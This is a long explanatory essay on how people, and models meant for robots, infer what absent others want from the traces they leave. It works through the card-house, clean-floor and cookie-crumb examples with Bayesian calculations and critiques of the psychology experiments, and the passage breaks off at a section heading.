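# How people infer what others want from the state of the world, and how the inference can be modelled

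## What does it mean to learn what someone wants from the state of the world?

People often work out what someone wants from how that person has left their surroundings, without seeing them act or hearing them speak. Someone who sees a coat over the back of a chair infers that its owner wants the seat kept free, and a guest who sees a row of shoes inside the front door infers that the hosts want shoes taken off. Psychologists study this ability as part of social cognition, the reasoning people do about other minds. Computer scientists are interested in it because a household robot that could do the same would need fewer instructions and would probably break fewer things.

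A visitor enters a room that is empty except for a house of cards and steps around it, although nobody has told them to. Lindner and Shah (2021) use this example in *Learning what to do by simulating the past* to ask how the visitor knows to do so. Somebody must have stacked the cards, which took a good deal of effort. People rarely spend that much effort on something they don't care about, so somebody probably wants the house to stand. This conclusion is about the builder's wishes and doesn't depend on the visitor's own. Lindner and Shah add that a visitor who would love to knock the cards over still knows that doing so would count as destruction.

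The final inference, from the builder's effort to what the builder still wants, is the weakest. The builder may have been passing the time and have left for good, or may be fetching a camera to film the collapse. Effort is good evidence of a *goal*, the outcome a person was pursuing on a particular occasion, but less direct evidence of a *preference*, a lasting ranking of outcomes. The visitor is still sensible to step around the cards, because the detour is only two paces and knocking them over could ruin an afternoon's work.

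The reasoning also works when nobody has built anything. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) applies it to a clean floor. If the people in the house wanted the floor dirty, it would be dirty, and if they didn't care, somebody would have walked across it in muddy shoes by now. We can therefore infer that they want it clean. Dust on a vase doesn't show that the owner wants it dusty, because dust settles whatever the owner wants. A state is informative about what someone wants when it would have been different if they had wanted something else.

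### Other ways of finding out

Most research on learning what people want starts from behaviour or from words. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, survey the sources that robotics researchers have used, which include a person demonstrating a task, picking the better of two attempts, pushing the robot's arm aside, giving an instruction and switching the robot off. They also list the state of the world, and make a useful distinction between information that people communicate on purpose and information that they "leak". Someone who lines up their shoes at the entrance is usually just putting shoes away, but anyone who sees the row can learn something about what that person wants.

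Someone who watches the shoes being put away learns more than someone who finds them afterwards, because the watcher also sees the order of events, the hesitations and the failed attempts. Instructions are limited in a different way, because they cover only what the speaker thought to mention. A host who asks for coffee does not add "and leave the card house alone". If the agent knocked it over on the way to the kitchen, that would be a *side effect*, a change that an agent causes while doing its task and that the task description does not mention. Shah argues in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* that a state is particularly good evidence about what an agent should leave unchanged, and that people are especially likely to forget to specify those things.

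General knowledge of what people like is harder to separate out. Lindner and Shah argue that past experience cannot explain the visitor's caution, since the visitor has presumably never seen such a thing before, and that evolution cannot either, since hunter-gatherers did not come across giant card houses. This is right about card houses but passes over general knowledge a little too quickly. Most adults know that people dislike having their handiwork wrecked, and that rule would be enough to protect the cards once the visitor recognised them as handiwork. The same cards scattered over the floor would get swept up. The visitor has to combine general knowledge (cards do not stack themselves, and stacking them is fiddly) with the state of the room to infer that somebody there went to the trouble of stacking them.

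### Detecting, reconstructing, explaining

In 2008 archaeologists working in a German cave found a vulture's wing bone, about 40,000 years old, with a V-shaped notch at one end and evenly rounded holes along its length. A replica produced recognisable musical notes, which suggested that the bone was a flute. The psychologists Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) open *Traces of Our Past* with this case and argue that people with no training make similar inferences all day long. The flute and the card house are both *traces*, physical changes that a person's actions leave behind and that are still visible after the person has gone.

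Jara-Ettinger and Schachner argue that reading a trace means solving three problems. An observer has to detect that a person or some other agent was there, determine what happened, and explain why the agent did it. A visitor who finds a house of cards, for example, notices that draughts and gravity don't produce storeys of leaning cards, pictures someone carefully setting pairs of cards against each other from the floor up, and infers that this person wanted the house to stand. The second step is called *event reconstruction*, which means inferring the actions that produced a trace as a step towards inferring why the person took them. It draws on what people know about objects, and the explanation that follows draws on what they know about minds. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner hold that people combine the two kinds of knowledge easily and from early in life, contrary to a common view in cognitive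 science that social reasoning works on faces, bodies and visible movement. In one line of experiments, people reconstructed a person's path from a small pile of cookie crumbs.

The account describes what an observer has to achieve. It does not imply that the brain works through three successive stages, and Jara-Ettinger and Schachner mention a case that would fit such stages badly. People who see a messy bedroom readily call its owner disorganised, and they do not seem to work out first the order in which the socks landed.

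### The working vocabulary

Getting numbers out of this reasoning takes a few technical terms, which psychologists and computer scientists largely share. One kitchen can supply the examples.

A *state* is a full description of how the world, or a modelled part of it, is at one moment: kettle empty, three dirty plates in the sink, vase on the windowsill. An *action* is something the person can do in that state, such as filling the kettle. A *feature* is a measured property of a state, for instance the number of dirty plates. A *reward function* is a rule that gives every state a number, and modellers use it to represent an agent's preferences. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, give it a simple form, a weighted sum of features:

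r(s) = θ · f(s)

Here f(s) lists the features of state s and θ lists their weights. If a dirty plate has weight −1 and a broken vase −10, a kitchen with three dirty plates scores −3, while a spotless kitchen with a broken vase scores −10. A person with these weights would rather have three dirty plates than a broken vase. Learning what this person wants means estimating θ.

A *Markov decision process* combines these parts. It consists of the possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the kitchen example, the probabilities would reflect that a full kettle boils a few steps after it goes on the hob and that a broken vase stays broken. Shah and colleagues also fix a *planning horizon*. When an observer sees only a final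 state, this is the number of time steps the observer assumes the person spent acting, which might cover one evening or a whole month of cooking.

A model in which people always take the best action fails as soon as someone makes a mistake, such as forgetting to put the milk away. The usual remedy is to model the person as a *softmax-rational agent*, which much of the robotics literature calls Boltzmann-rational. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is the total reward it can expect after taking that action and β sets how reliably it picks the better action. With β = 1 and a choice between returning the milk to the fridge and leaving it out, the agent returns it about 95% of the time if that is better by 3 units, but only about 52% of the time if it is better by 0.1.

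*Bayes' rule* turns such predictions into inferences. The probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is proportional to the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis times the hypothesis's probability beforehand. A warm kettle favours "somebody is at home" over "everyone has been out since morning", because a kettle is seldom warm when the house has been empty for hours.

### Working backwards from actions

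A planner starts from a goal and looks for actions that will achieve it. *Inverse planning* means inferring a person's goals by asking which goals would make their actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, introduce the idea with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and hurried off to the next one. Their model weighs such explanations with Bayes' rule:

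P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The middle term comes from a Markov decision process. The agent receives a small penalty for each step until it reaches its goal, so a softmax-rational agent mostly takes short routes. If a route would be a poor way to reach some goal, taking it is evidence that the agent doesn't have that goal.

Baker and colleagues tested this on sixteen people from MIT's subject pool, who watched a dot move through simple mazes containing three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation paused partway and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. When the dot went around a solid wall in the middle of the maze, viewers gave A and B similar ratings, since the route suited both. In other mazes, the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. When the dot took the same detour there, viewers rated B lower, because a dot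 heading for B would have gone through the gap.

Their best model, in which the agent occasionally switches goals, correlated with the viewers' ratings at 0.97. But a crude rule that picks whichever goal the dot last moved towards reached 0.96, so the case for inverse planning rests on the mazes where the two disagree. At one point in the gap mazes, the dot's latest steps fitted A and B equally well, and the crude rule rated them nearly equal, but viewers who had seen the dot go around the gap thought A almost twice as likely. They were using the whole path, including the shortcut the dot had not taken. In a second experiment, also with sixteen people, viewers judged what the goal had been at an earlier moment. The goal-switching model correlated with their judgements at 0.95, the crude rule at 0.91, and a model with one fixed goal at only 0.57. The samples are small and the mazes simple,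 but the effect of the gap is hard to explain unless viewers compared what the dot did with what it could have done.

A similar comparison applies when nobody saw people move. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that can reach its destination by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people must have been avoiding it, and the robot has reason to keep off it too.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) extended the approach beyond goals in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. Their model uses an agent's movements to infer what it believes, wants and can see, all at once.

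Computer scientists call a closely related computation *inverse reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines the inverse problem as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy (its rule for choosing actions) or from its observed behaviour. Baker and colleagues use both names for their method, and a goal in their mazes is a very simple reward function, with a penalty for every step until the agent arrives. The two fields differ mostly in purpose. Psychologists compare the output with people's judgements, whereas roboticists want a reward function that a machine can act on.

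Behaviour alone never fully determines what someone wants. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) points out that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good. Under the softmax assumption, an agent that cared about nothing would choose at random. With the nine moves available in Baker's mazes, it would follow a given ten-step route across open floor about once in 3.5 billion attempts, so a purposeful-looking path is strong evidence against indifference. Similar goals, such as reaching the door and reaching the coat hook beside it, are harder to tell apart. An observer can do so only with further evidence or prior assumptions about what people want.

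### When only the state is left

Standard inverse reinforcement learning uses whole trajectories as data, meaning the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Someone who walks into a room afterwards sees only the last state. Baker and colleagues drew a trail behind their moving dot as a memory aid. If they had shown only the square where it stopped, viewers could not have seen which way it went around the wall and would have lost much of the evidence about B.

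The missing actions do not block the inference, but they make it much longer. Lopez-Brau (2023), in *The Social Representation of the Physical World*, divides the problem in two: how likely a goal is to lead to certain actions, which is a matter of psychology, and how likely those actions are to leave a certain trace, which is a matter of physics. Since nobody saw the actions, a full calculation adds up the possibilities:

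P(state | goal) = the sum, over every possible past, of P(state | past) × P(past | goal)

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal given the state. Shah and colleagues use this kind of sum, with reward functions in place of goals, to have a robot learn from a single state.

The clean floor example illustrates this inference, using invented numbers. Suppose a person who does not care about the floor leaves a lasting mark on one crossing in ten, a careful person leaves one on one crossing in a hundred, and nobody mops. After twenty crossings, the floor is still clean with probability 0.12 if the person is indifferent and 0.82 if they are careful. An observer who began at even odds should now be about 87% confident that the person is careful. After only two crossings, the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.98, and the observer should be only about 55% confident. The observer's confidence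 therefore depends on the planning horizon they assume, here the number of crossings, which they cannot tell from the floor.

The sum is short when there are only three or four possible crossings. A month of life in a kitchen has more possible pasts than anyone could list, yet the visitor steps around the cards at once. One question is how people do this, including which pasts they consider, how accurate they are, and whether their judgements follow the Bayesian calculation or some shortcut that resembles it. Another is whether a machine can do it after one look at a home. People already know how cards fall and which properties of a room matter to those who live there. Shah and colleagues gave their robot both kinds of knowledge, in the form of a model of how its world changes and a hand-written list of features.

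## How do people tell that someone has been at work?

A visitor who steps around a house of cards has already concluded that somebody built it. People don't need to draw that conclusion about most of what they see, because wind, gravity and growth explain it well enough. But when walkers see a knee-high stack of flat stones beside a path, they take it for a cairn that somebody built to mark the way, even though it contains only stones.

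Psychologists have looked for the cue people use to tell the cairn from the pebbles. One candidate is order, because people, unlike the wind, often tidy things. Another is the small mistakes people make when working by hand. The experiments suggest that neither cue is a reliable sign of a person by itself, and that people also consider what else could have produced the scene.

### What infants expect

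In *Early understandings of the link between agents and order*, Newman, Keil and colleagues (2010) asked whether infants connect order with agents, meaning people, animals and anything else that acts of its own accord. In Lopez-Brau's description of the display, twelve-month-olds saw a messy pile of red and blue blocks become two neat columns sorted by colour, or the reverse. A curtain hid the blocks while they changed, and the apparent cause was a ball, either plain or with features such as eyes.

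The researchers measured how long the infants looked, assuming that infants look longer at what surprises them. They looked longer when the plain ball had apparently tidied the blocks than when it had scattered them. When the ball had eyes, they looked about equally long at both outcomes. According to Yale Scientific's *Through the Eyes of Children*, later experiments replaced the balls with a human hand and a robotic hand and found the same pattern.

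So the infants expected only disorder from an inanimate object but either outcome from an agent. Preschool children showed the same pattern in a task described in Scientific American's *"Natural Theologians" Are God's Psychoanalysts*. They heard that either the wind or an older sister had changed a boy's things while he was away, then pointed to the pile that looked most like the result. Children who had heard about the wind pointed only to the messy pile, while those who had heard about the sister were equally likely to choose either pile. Children in the task had great difficulty explaining their choices and mostly just described the piles again.

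Lili Ma and Fei Xu published a similar result for nine-month-olds in 2013. Bower's *Babies see human hand behind ordered events* describes the set-up that Ma had presented at an earlier conference. Babies of nine to ten months first saw that a mechanical claw or an adult's hand could pick up yellow and red ping-pong balls and drop them into a container. Nine balls then rolled one at a time down a chute into a clear tube, while a barrier hid whatever had put them in. The colours came either in a pattern, such as two yellows and a red three times over, or in a jumble. When the experimenters removed the barrier after a pattern, the babies looked much longer at a claw than at a hand. After a jumble they looked slightly longer at the hand, but the difference was too small to suggest a strong expectation. The babies had already seen that the claw could handle the balls, so their surprise was presumably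 about the pattern.

The ping-pong balls show why order counts as evidence. Six yellow balls and three red ones can come down a chute in 84 different orders. If they come out at random, the neat pattern has a probability of 1 in 84, the same as any particular jumble, but the two differ in how likely a person is to produce them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person chooses one of four neat patterns half the time and otherwise grabs balls at random. Each neat pattern then has a probability of about 0.13 if a person did it and 0.012 if a machine dropped the balls at random, so the person is about 11 times as likely to produce it. The machine is only twice as likely as the person to produce any given jumble. This would fit the babies' weak reaction to jumbles, although nobody has shown that babies weigh evidence this way.

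Looking time is an indirect measure, and researchers have long argued about what it means. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 76 studies of early physical and psychological reasoning, with 1,899 infants between 3 and 12 months old, and found that both kinds of novelty matter. A baby may therefore stare at something because it looks new, whatever the baby believes about its cause. The comparisons in the ball and claw experiments partly guard against this problem. If neat columns were simply more interesting, infants should have looked longer at them with either ball. If claws were more interesting than hands, babies should have stared at the claw after a jumble too.

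The infant results don't show how infants come to connect order with agents. George Newman, who led the block experiments, suspects that a foundation for this connection is present very early and supports later learning. Schachner and Kim (2018), in *Entropy, order and agency*, point out that infants see people organising toys and laundry all the time, and could learn within a year to associate tidy things with people.

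### When gravity can produce the order

If the connection between order and agents is a learned association, order should make people think of an agent whatever else they know about the scene, just as the smell of toast makes them think of breakfast. Schachner and Kim tested this prediction on adults with an animated staircase whose steps were xylophone bars. A pipe at the top could release either a billiard ball, which would roll down, or a cartoon character called Fred, who could move as he liked. A curtain covered the staircase, five notes sounded, and listeners rated which had come out of the pipe, from −2 (definitely the ball) to +2 (definitely Fred).

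On one staircase the bars ran from high to low, so a rolling ball would play a descending scale. On the other, Schachner and Kim shuffled the bars, so a rolling ball would play a jumble. Sixty adults heard three tunes on each staircase and gave these average ratings:

| Tune | Bars in descending order | Bars shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Descending scale | −0.72 | +1.07 |
| Jumbled notes | +1.20 | −0.43 |
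| Ascending scale | +0.82 | +0.87 |

The descending scale is the same five notes in both columns, but listeners credited it to Fred when the ball could not have played it and to the ball when it could. The jumbled notes showed the opposite pattern, with listeners crediting them to Fred on the orderly staircase and to the ball on the other one. A ball rolling downhill could not play the ascending scale on either staircase, and the ratings for that scale barely differed between the two.

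Bayes' rule predicts this reversal. For a given tune and staircase, the odds on Fred are:

P(Fred | tune, staircase) / P(ball | tune, staircase) = [P(tune | Fred, staircase) / P(tune | ball, staircase)] × [P(Fred) / P(ball)]

Suppose Fred and the ball are equally likely beforehand, and Fred plays a descending scale one time in five on either staircase. On the orderly staircase the ball is certain to play that scale, so hearing it favours the ball by 5 to 1. On the shuffled staircase the ball cannot play it, so it must have been Fred. Psychologists call the first case *explaining away*, meaning that a good alternative cause weakens the evidence for the cause one first thought of. If people relied on a fixed association between order and agents, they would judge by the tune alone and give the descending scale the same rating in both columns.

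The formula also explains the ball's lukewarm ratings. The ball can play only one tune on each staircase, but Fred can play any of those tunes, including the ball's, so hearing the ball's tune never rules him out. Listeners who thought he liked playing scales had good reason to give ratings near the middle.

People might still rely partly on an association with order, in addition to causal reasoning. On the orderly staircase, the ball could play neither the ascending scale nor the jumble, but only the scale was orderly. If order itself had an effect, the scale should have scored higher than the jumble. It scored lower, though the difference may well be due to chance (p = 0.10). Sixty people are too few to exclude a small effect of order, but nothing in these data suggests one.

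The listeners had an easier task than most observers because they knew the only two possible causes. Schachner and Kim acknowledge this, and suggest that with less certainty people could average over the possible causes, giving more weight to the more likely ones. A harder problem is that the listeners gave considered ratings, which would look the same if order had first made them think of Fred and they had then corrected themselves. Schachner and Kim also excluded 34 people, 24 of them for failing questions such as which step played the highest note. This is reasonable in a test of whether understanding the staircase changes the inference, but it makes the result little evidence of how often people have that understanding.

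Infants may do some explaining away too. Lopez-Brau cites an experiment in which infants saw an inert object fly into a scene and then expected an agent at the place it had come from. Infants who had earlier seen that the object could move by itself did not infer a hidden agent.

If people judge by what nature could have done, a model based only on physics should predict when they suspect that a person was involved. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and colleagues (2021) built such a model in *Detecting the involvement of agents through physical reasoning*. Their scenes show one, two or three blocks at the bottom of a cardboard box. The blocks may have dropped there through a funnel in the top, or someone may have reached in through the side and moved them. The model simulates the drop 10,000 times in a physics engine, the type of software that makes objects fall and collide in video games, and scores how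 close the simulated blocks land to the observed ones. The score allows for sideways differences but hardly any difference in height, so a block on top of another never counts as a match for a block beside it.

In the experiment, 160 people rated how likely it was that a person had moved some or all of the blocks in 34 scenes. The model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.86. When two blocks were stacked far from the funnel, people suspected that someone had moved them. They thought a stack directly under the funnel was more likely to be natural when the blocks were heavy, presumably because light ones would have bounced off each other. The height of the box also affected their ratings. Lopez-Brau calls the effects of height and weight subtle, and each person saw only one combination of the two, but the effects are hard to explain with a rule that considers only how tidy the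 picture looks.

This model estimates how likely the scene is if nobody intervened, but not how likely it is if somebody did, and a Bayesian inference needs both. The exact scatter of leaves on a lawn is very improbable, yet nobody suspects that someone arranged them, because nobody would have a reason to want that scatter over any other. Lopez-Brau suggests that a model might predict people's judgements better if it also included what a person would be likely and able to do.

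### Small mistakes

An object can be so orderly that it seems less likely to be a person's work. Lopez-Brau asks readers to imagine two sheets of black paper, each with a grid of round holes. If the grid is perfect, the maker must have had a stencil or some other special tool. If the holes are a little uneven, they look like the work of someone with scissors. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner attribute this to human limitations. People's hands slip and their attention wanders, so flaws of the right kind are evidence that a person made the object. They cite a 2020 study by Judge and colleagues, in which people were more likely to think that overly perfect objects were made in a factory than by hand. The distinction matters in practice because other research they cite found that people value handmade objects more than factory-made ones.

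Errors suggest that a person made something only when there is order around them. Someone cutting holes in a sheet with scissors will probably make a nearly regular grid, a machine will make a regular one, and insects will chew holes anywhere. The grid rules out insects, and the unevenness helps to distinguish the person from the machine. If the holes followed no pattern, the sheet would not look handmade.

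Lopez-Brau also tested whether small errors draw attention. People saw seven or nine towers of three blocks for three-quarters of a second and pressed a key to report whether a target tower was among them. The target was either a crooked tower among straight ones or a straight tower among crooked ones. The hundred people who did this version of the task were better at finding the crooked tower. Their average sensitivity, a score that combines correct detections with false alarms, was 2.94 for crooked targets and 2.29 for straight ones. They also answered faster when the target was crooked (0.83 seconds) than when it was straight (0.90 seconds). A second experiment with another hundred people gave nearly the same results.

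These differences might have nothing to do with people's handiwork, because one odd item among identical ones is usually easy to find, whereas a straight tower among crooked ones has to stand out from neighbours that all differ from each other. Lopez-Brau had control groups search displays in which gaps between the blocks stopped them from looking like towers. The advantage in sensitivity fell from 0.65 to 0.27 in the first experiment and from 0.60 to 0.24 in the second. Lopez-Brau concludes that attention may be specialised for traces of people's handiwork.

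The figures fit equally well with a less interesting explanation, that the advantage for crooked targets shrank in the control task because that task was much harder. Sensitivity there was around 1 throughout, and an advantage is likely to shrink when everyone is doing badly. The advantage hardly changed in proportion: sensitivity was 28% higher for crooked targets than for straight ones with towers and 29% higher with separated blocks, and in the second experiment the figures were 26% and 28%. The "slight" misalignments were also not especially slight, with blocks turned by 15 to 35 degrees and shifted by up to nearly half their width. Participants did not have to say who or what had built the towers, and a straight tower of blocks is as plainly somebody's work as a crooked one. The study shows that crooked towers are easy to spot, but the finding about factory-made objects is better evidence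 that people use errors to infer a maker, because it concerns their beliefs about where an object came from.

### Seeing design where there is none

Rousseau wrote in *Emile* in 1762 that "the visible order of the universe proclaims a supreme intelligence." This is the argument from design, which holds that order in nature must have an author. Many psychologists trace its appeal to the way people detect agents. In their view, which Jara-Ettinger and Schachner credit to Barrett (2000), people innately detect agents too readily, even where they have no clear way of explaining what they see. Keil and Newman (2015) call the inference a "cognitive compulsion" in the subtitle of *Order, Order Everywhere, and Only an Agent to Think*.

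The usual reason for expecting an overactive detector is that a missed detection can do much more harm than a false alarm. Someone who mistakes a creaking floorboard for a burglar loses a few minutes' sleep, while someone who ignores a real burglar may lose a great deal more. If the second mistake is a hundred times as harmful as the first, getting up to check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a burglar is above about 1%. But a person can check the hall while thinking it almost certainly empty, so this good argument for checking is a poor argument for believing there is a burglar. It is also hard to see how the argument extends to snowflakes and eyes, which pose no threat.

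The best-known evidence that people over-attribute agency is an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, which *Agent tracking* recounts. They showed 34 people a silent film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a rectangle, and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings or persons with mental states. But they need not have believed that the shapes were alive, just as readers don't believe that a novel's characters are real. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that movement leads people to describe things as having minds, but weaker evidence that people mistakenly believe those things have minds. The viewers also saw the shapes move, whereas the argument from design starts from things that are already there.

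An infant study, *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, comes closer to showing a real bias. Six-month-olds who saw a mechanical claw block an agent's goal afterwards treated the claw itself as an agent. Infants who saw the claw help, or simply open or close a box, did not. A claw probably has an operator whether it helps or hinders, so sound inference would not explain why infants treated only the hindering claw as an agent. The bias here is towards finding an agent behind harm, which would better explain why people blame misfortune on evil spirits than why they see design in a flower.

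The connection with religious belief is less direct. Scientific American says the experiment with the wind and the sister has clear implications for creationism. Newman was more cautious. He told Yale Scientific that the research neither supports nor disproves intelligent design, but that early intuitions about order might predispose people towards it. The children were also right that wind does not tidy bedrooms. Creationism also requires believing that no other process without a mind could produce order, and the experiment did not show the children a process that could.

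*Implicit pattern learning predicts individual differences in belief in God* relates belief in God among adults in the United States and Afghanistan to how well they pick up patterns without conscious effort. It proposes that such learning gives people a sense that the universe is orderly, which inclines them towards religious belief. The proposed direction of cause rests partly on theory, and belief could also influence how orderly the world seems. Even if the proposal is right, it does not require an overactive detector, because people who are good at learning real patterns may still explain them wrongly.

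Schachner and Kim offer an explanation that needs no special detector. A listener who did not know that a rolling ball could play a scale would reasonably credit the scale to Fred. Similarly, someone who does not know how natural selection could produce an eye will find a designer the best explanation available. In the formula for Fred and the ball, a person already confident that a creator exists also starts with higher prior odds on design, and so needs less evidence to accept it in a particular case.

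The two accounts differ over what should happen when people learn the natural explanation. If people are reasoning about causes, order in nature should then suggest a designer less strongly. If they rely on a fixed association, it should keep suggesting one, and several researchers hold that it does, even in people who have learned about evolution. Schachner and Kim answer that many people have not fully understood natural selection. This is plausible, because natural selection is much harder to picture than a ball rolling downstairs, but it is hard to disprove, because anyone who still sees design can be said not to have understood fully. A fairer test would first measure how well people can work out what selection would produce, much as the questions about high and low notes did for the staircase, and then check whether those who do it well feel less drawn to a designer.

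## How do people work out what an absent person was trying to do?

Someone finds cookie crumbs on the floor of a room with two doors, a desk, a sofa and a television. A person obviously dropped them, and their position may help show where that person was going. If the crumbs lie between one of the doors and the sofa, and the desk is on the far side of the room, the sofa is the better guess. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022) turned this kind of guess into a calculation and compared the results with people's judgements.

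They propose that people reconstruct the path the person walked. Anyone who knew the whole path would also know the door and the goal, because these are its two ends. The crumbs mark only one point on the path, so the observer has to consider which paths pass through that point and how sensible each would have been for someone heading to the desk, the sofa or the television.

### The model

The model treats the room as a grid of squares. A visitor comes in through a door d and walks to a goal g, one square at a time, without crossing walls. The observer sees a scene s, which consists of the doors, the goals, the walls and one pile of crumbs, and wants to know how likely each combination of door and goal is:

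P(d, g | s) ∝ P(s | d, g) × P(d, g)

The last term is the prior, meaning how likely that door and goal were before anyone saw the crumbs. The term before it is a sum over paths, written t:

P(s | d, g) = the sum, over every path t, of P(s | t) × P(t | d, g)

The observer has to sum over possible pasts, as with any trace, but here each possible past is a single walk across a room.

P(t | d, g) is the probability that someone who enters through d and wants to reach g will take path t. It comes from modelling the person as a softmax-rational agent that loses 1 point for each step and gains up to 100 at its goal. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Lopez-Brau and colleagues set the agent's temperature, 1/β, to 0.15, so it moves very efficiently. A step in the wrong direction wastes two moves, so if later losses count in full, the agent is about 600,000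 times less likely to take it than a step in the right direction. When two directions are equally good, it chooses each half the time. A standard planner would return only one shortest route, and every other route would count as a mistake, even if it were just as short.

P(s | t) is the probability that someone on path t leaves the crumbs where the observer found them. The model assumes that the visitor drops one pile at a random point along the path. The probability is therefore 1/|t| if the path passes the crumbs, where |t| is the number of steps in the path, and 0 if it doesn't.

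Lopez-Brau and colleagues chose these settings and registered the model's predictions before collecting any data, so they could not have tuned the model to fit the participants' responses.

### A worked example

In one example, a room is five squares wide and five squares long, with a door in the bottom left corner. Goal A is in the bottom right corner, goal B in the top left and goal C in the top right. The visitor was equally likely to want any of the three goals. The crumbs are on the first square along the bottom wall, next to the door.

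Someone going to A walks four steps along the bottom wall and always passes the crumbs. Someone going to B walks straight up along the left wall and never passes them. Someone going to C takes four steps across and four steps up, in any order. Half the time the first step is across, which takes them past the crumbs.

| Goal | Chance of passing the crumbs | Steps | Likelihood of the scene | Posterior probability |
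|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 × 1/4 = 1/4 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1/2 | 8 | 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16 | 0.2 |

The likelihoods add up to 5/16, and dividing each one by this total gives the posterior probabilities.

C is less probable than A because only half of the walks to C pass the crumbs and those walks are twice as long. A visitor who drops one pile on an eight-step walk has twice as many places to drop it, so any particular square is half as likely. If length made no difference, the probability of A would be only 2/3. The penalty for length assumes that the visitor drops a single pile. It would not apply to someone who scatters crumbs at every step, because they would leave some on every square they crossed.

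The pile's position also matters. If the crumbs were two squares further along the bottom wall, every walk to A would still pass them, but a visitor going to C would have to choose "across" three times in a row, which happens one time in eight, so the probability of A would rise to 0.94. A pile in the middle of the room would point to C, because only walks to C go there.

Knowledge of the visitor's habits can offset the evidence from the crumbs. If the observer knew that this person went to C four times as often as to A, the original pile would leave the two goals equally likely. In a room with several doors, the observer does the same calculation for every combination of door and goal, then adds up the probabilities of the combinations that share a goal. In one of the rooms that Lopez-Brau and colleagues used, the crumbs clearly pointed to one goal but gave little evidence about which door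 the visitor had used, because sensible routes from both doors passed them.

### Judging doors and goals

In the first experiment, 40 adults in the United States judged 23 rooms of seven by seven squares, with goals in three of the corners and up to three doors. Lopez-Brau and colleagues told them that the visitor was equally likely to use any door and was going directly to one goal. Participants then used sliders to rate how likely each goal was, and each door if there was more than one. Across the rooms, the crumbs ranged from almost no help to nearly conclusive. The researchers also made sure that participants could not always succeed by choosing the goal nearest the crumbs, or by drawing a straight line from the door through the crumbs.

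The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.94, with similar results for goals (0.95) and doors (0.92). People were also unsure in the rooms where the model's predictions were uncertain. For comparison, Lopez-Brau and colleagues trained a regression to predict people's choices of goal from surface features of the rooms (the number of doors and the distances from the crumbs to the doors and goals). Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at only 0.49.

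The difference is large, but the regression was a weak baseline. It was trained on 22 rooms at a time, using only the goal people rated highest in each, so its training data left out how confident people were. It also had no direct measure of whether the crumbs lay on the way from a door to a goal. A better shortcut would compare the direct walk to each goal with the walk via the crumbs, and reject the goal if the walk via the crumbs is longer. This requires a few distances but no imagined paths. In the worked example it would correctly reject B, but it would rate A and C equally.

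The published comparisons do not include this shortcut of checking for detours. It might do quite well, as a crude rule did in Baker and colleagues' mazes. The best rooms for testing it are those where the crumbs lie on a direct route to two goals but favour one of them. Lopez-Brau and colleagues report that people's confidence followed the model's in rooms where the evidence favoured one goal but was not conclusive. This is evidence that people do more than check for detours, although it doesn't show how much worse the shortcut would have done.

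A follow-up experiment with 160 people tested whether they could combine the crumbs with knowledge about the visitor. Red crosses showed which doors, or which goals, the same visitor had chosen on nine earlier visits. One goal might have six crosses, another two, and the third only one. Participants judged the tenth visit from the crosses and the crumbs, and the model used the nine earlier visits to set its prior. The model's predictions and participants' judgments had a correlation of 0.91. Someone who keeps returning to the same corner probably has a lasting preference for it, so participants were using evidence of a preference to help them infer a goal.

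### Drawing the path

Participants could give good ratings without imagining a path, so in the second experiment Lopez-Brau and colleagues showed the same 23 rooms to another 40 adults and asked them to draw the visitor's route by clicking on squares. The route only had to start at a door, pass through the crumbs and end at a goal.

Lopez-Brau and colleagues compared their model with a random walker that chooses any direction except straight back. On average, the routes people drew were about 17,000 times as probable under the model as under the random walk, and the model did better in every room. This was an easy test, because a random walker rarely reaches a goal and any model in which people head for one would beat it. A more informative result is that the drawn routes mostly looked like the model's own, although people took more detours than its almost perfect walker.

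For each room, Lopez-Brau and colleagues also calculated the proportion of drawn routes that ended at each goal and started at each door. These proportions correlated at 0.89 with the ratings from the first experiment. The match would have been weaker if everyone had drawn the single most probable route. In the worked example, all 40 people would then have drawn a route to A, although A has a probability of only 0.8. Lopez-Brau and colleagues conclude that people sample routes, drawing likely ones often and unlikely ones occasionally.

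Differences between people could produce the same proportions. If 32 people were convinced that the visitor went to A and eight were convinced that it was C, the group would also split 80 to 20, but nobody would be sampling. Each person drew only one route per room, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better test would be to show each person the same room several times, far enough apart that they forget their earlier answers, and check whether their routes vary.

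The second group also had to draw routes, whereas the first group could have made their ratings without imagining any. The correlation between the groups shows that people's explicit reconstructions agree with their judgements about doors and goals, but not that the judgements came from reconstructions. The first group did have some encouragement to think about walking, because they had to say which corner was farthest from the first door before they could submit their ratings for a room.

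### One visitor or two?

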